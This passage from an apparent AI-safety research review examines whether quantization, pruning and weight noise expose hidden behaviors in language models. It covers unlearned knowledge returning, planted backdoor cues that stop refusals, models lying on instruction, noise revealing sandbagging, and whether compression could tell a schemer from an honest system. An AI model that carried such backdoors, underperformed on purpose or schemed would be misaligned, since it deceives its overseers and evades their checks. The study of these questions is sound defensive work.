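Compression can change behavior that ordinary tests had seemed to settle. A well-studied case is unlearning, which is further training that suppresses particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, while trying to keep everything else. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that rounding the weights afterwards can bring the "forgotten" knowledge back. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, measured this on a test based on news articles. At full precision, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, compared with about 54% after rounding to 4 bits.

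With one unlearning method, rounding raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 27 to 51 and the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep from 23 to 46. Rounding thus undid much of the unlearning, including the harm to knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

*QUAIL* (2026) attributes the effect to the small size of the changes. If weights lie between −1 and 1, rounding to 4 bits divides this range into 16 intervals, each 0.125 wide. A weight that unlearning shifts by 0.001 has a 0.8% chance of crossing into a neighboring interval. More than 99% of the weights therefore round to the same values as before, and the two networks become almost identical.

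This is probably only part of the explanation. The few weights that cross move by 0.125, so the average shift across many weights is about the same as before rounding, but much noisier. Wang and colleagues point to this noise. Around the unlearned weights, the loss on the material to be forgotten changes steeply in every direction they plotted, while the loss on the other material changes much more gradually. Small random changes therefore damage the forgetting more than the model's other abilities.

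A behavior that tolerates little noise in the weights takes many bits to specify, according to the measures based on flat minima and volume. The order in which behaviors disappear as the weights become coarser could therefore roughly indicate which behaviors take more bits. That would be a closer measure of the difference between a schemer and an honest system than the size of the whole network is. However, rounding might erase scheming that a small late change in training had produced, or bring back scheming that such a change had removed.

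### Hidden behaviors in compressed models

Other behaviors survive rounding easily. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) includes a control model with an ordinary planted behavior, triggered by a certain cue, that worked almost 100% of the time at every precision tested.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rounded language models can still distinguish true statements from false ones. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time at 16 bits and 95 to 97% at 4 bits. Two versions with 2-bit weights scored 85% and 68%. When the prompt told rounded models to lie, they often gave false answers, although their internal activity still distinguished true statements from false ones. A quarter of the original bits was enough for lying on instruction, which requires a model to represent one answer and give another,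 though it isn't scheming.

The most direct evidence on pruning comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted hidden behaviors in language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then pruned the models in five ways, removing up to 90% of the parts or weights. They expected the planted behaviors to disappear first, because a short round of fine-tuning would create a small local circuit, whereas general abilities are spread redundantly across the network.

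The results seemed to agree for one type of behavior, in which a cue stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the other main layers cut it to 7%. The models still scored 43 to 45% on MMLU, about three quarters of the original score according to Hughes and colleagues.

That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because guessing gives 25% on MMLU. The pruned models kept 55 to 61% of their lead over guessing, compared with 48% and 33% of the planted behavior. When Hughes and colleagues instead removed half of the individual weights throughout the network, the success rate fell to 2% and MMLU to about 30%. That left about 10% of the behavior and 15% of the lead, so the two declined by similar proportions. Carrying out a harmful request also takes general ability, which may account for some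 of the decline in the behavior.

The second type of behavior, in which a cue makes the model's answers strongly negative, was no more fragile than general ability. At 50% sparsity, its success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, almost in proportion to the lead on MMLU. At 90%, MMLU accuracy was down to the level of guessing, but the success rate had risen to between 61 and 81%. Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that the behavior persists and sometimes grows stronger. The automatic judge may instead have misclassified the output of a badly damaged model as negative. Pruning the corresponding clean models, which Hughes and colleagues had also trained, would help to decide between these explanations, but they report pruning results only for the models with planted behaviors.

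A related paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), did include a comparison with normal models, but it added noise to the weights instead of compressing them. It tested models that deliberately underperformed, mostly because they were prompted to. Small random changes to the weights raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. In most trials, the improvement was greater than any that noise produced in the same model when it was trying to do well. In these models, the deliberate underperformance was more fragile than the ability it hid. But a model that follows an instruction to underperform has no goal of its own to protect, so it may be a poor guide to how robust a schemer's reasoning would be.

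None of these studies compresses a schemer-like model and an honest one that behave identically in training. The models can also do their ordinary tasks without the planted behaviors, so these behaviors resemble the fast deceiver's check more than the slow deceiver's reasoning. To test the slow deceiver, researchers would need a model whose good performance depends on a hidden objective, and a matched model that performs equally well without one.

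None of these experiments addresses a separate difficulty with distillation. If a scheming teacher behaves well on all the prompts used, the student is trained only on good behavior and could learn to produce it for an honest reason or a scheming one. If a smaller student matched the teacher's scores, we therefore still wouldn't know whether it had the teacher's goal, and the original question about schemers would apply again to the student's own training.
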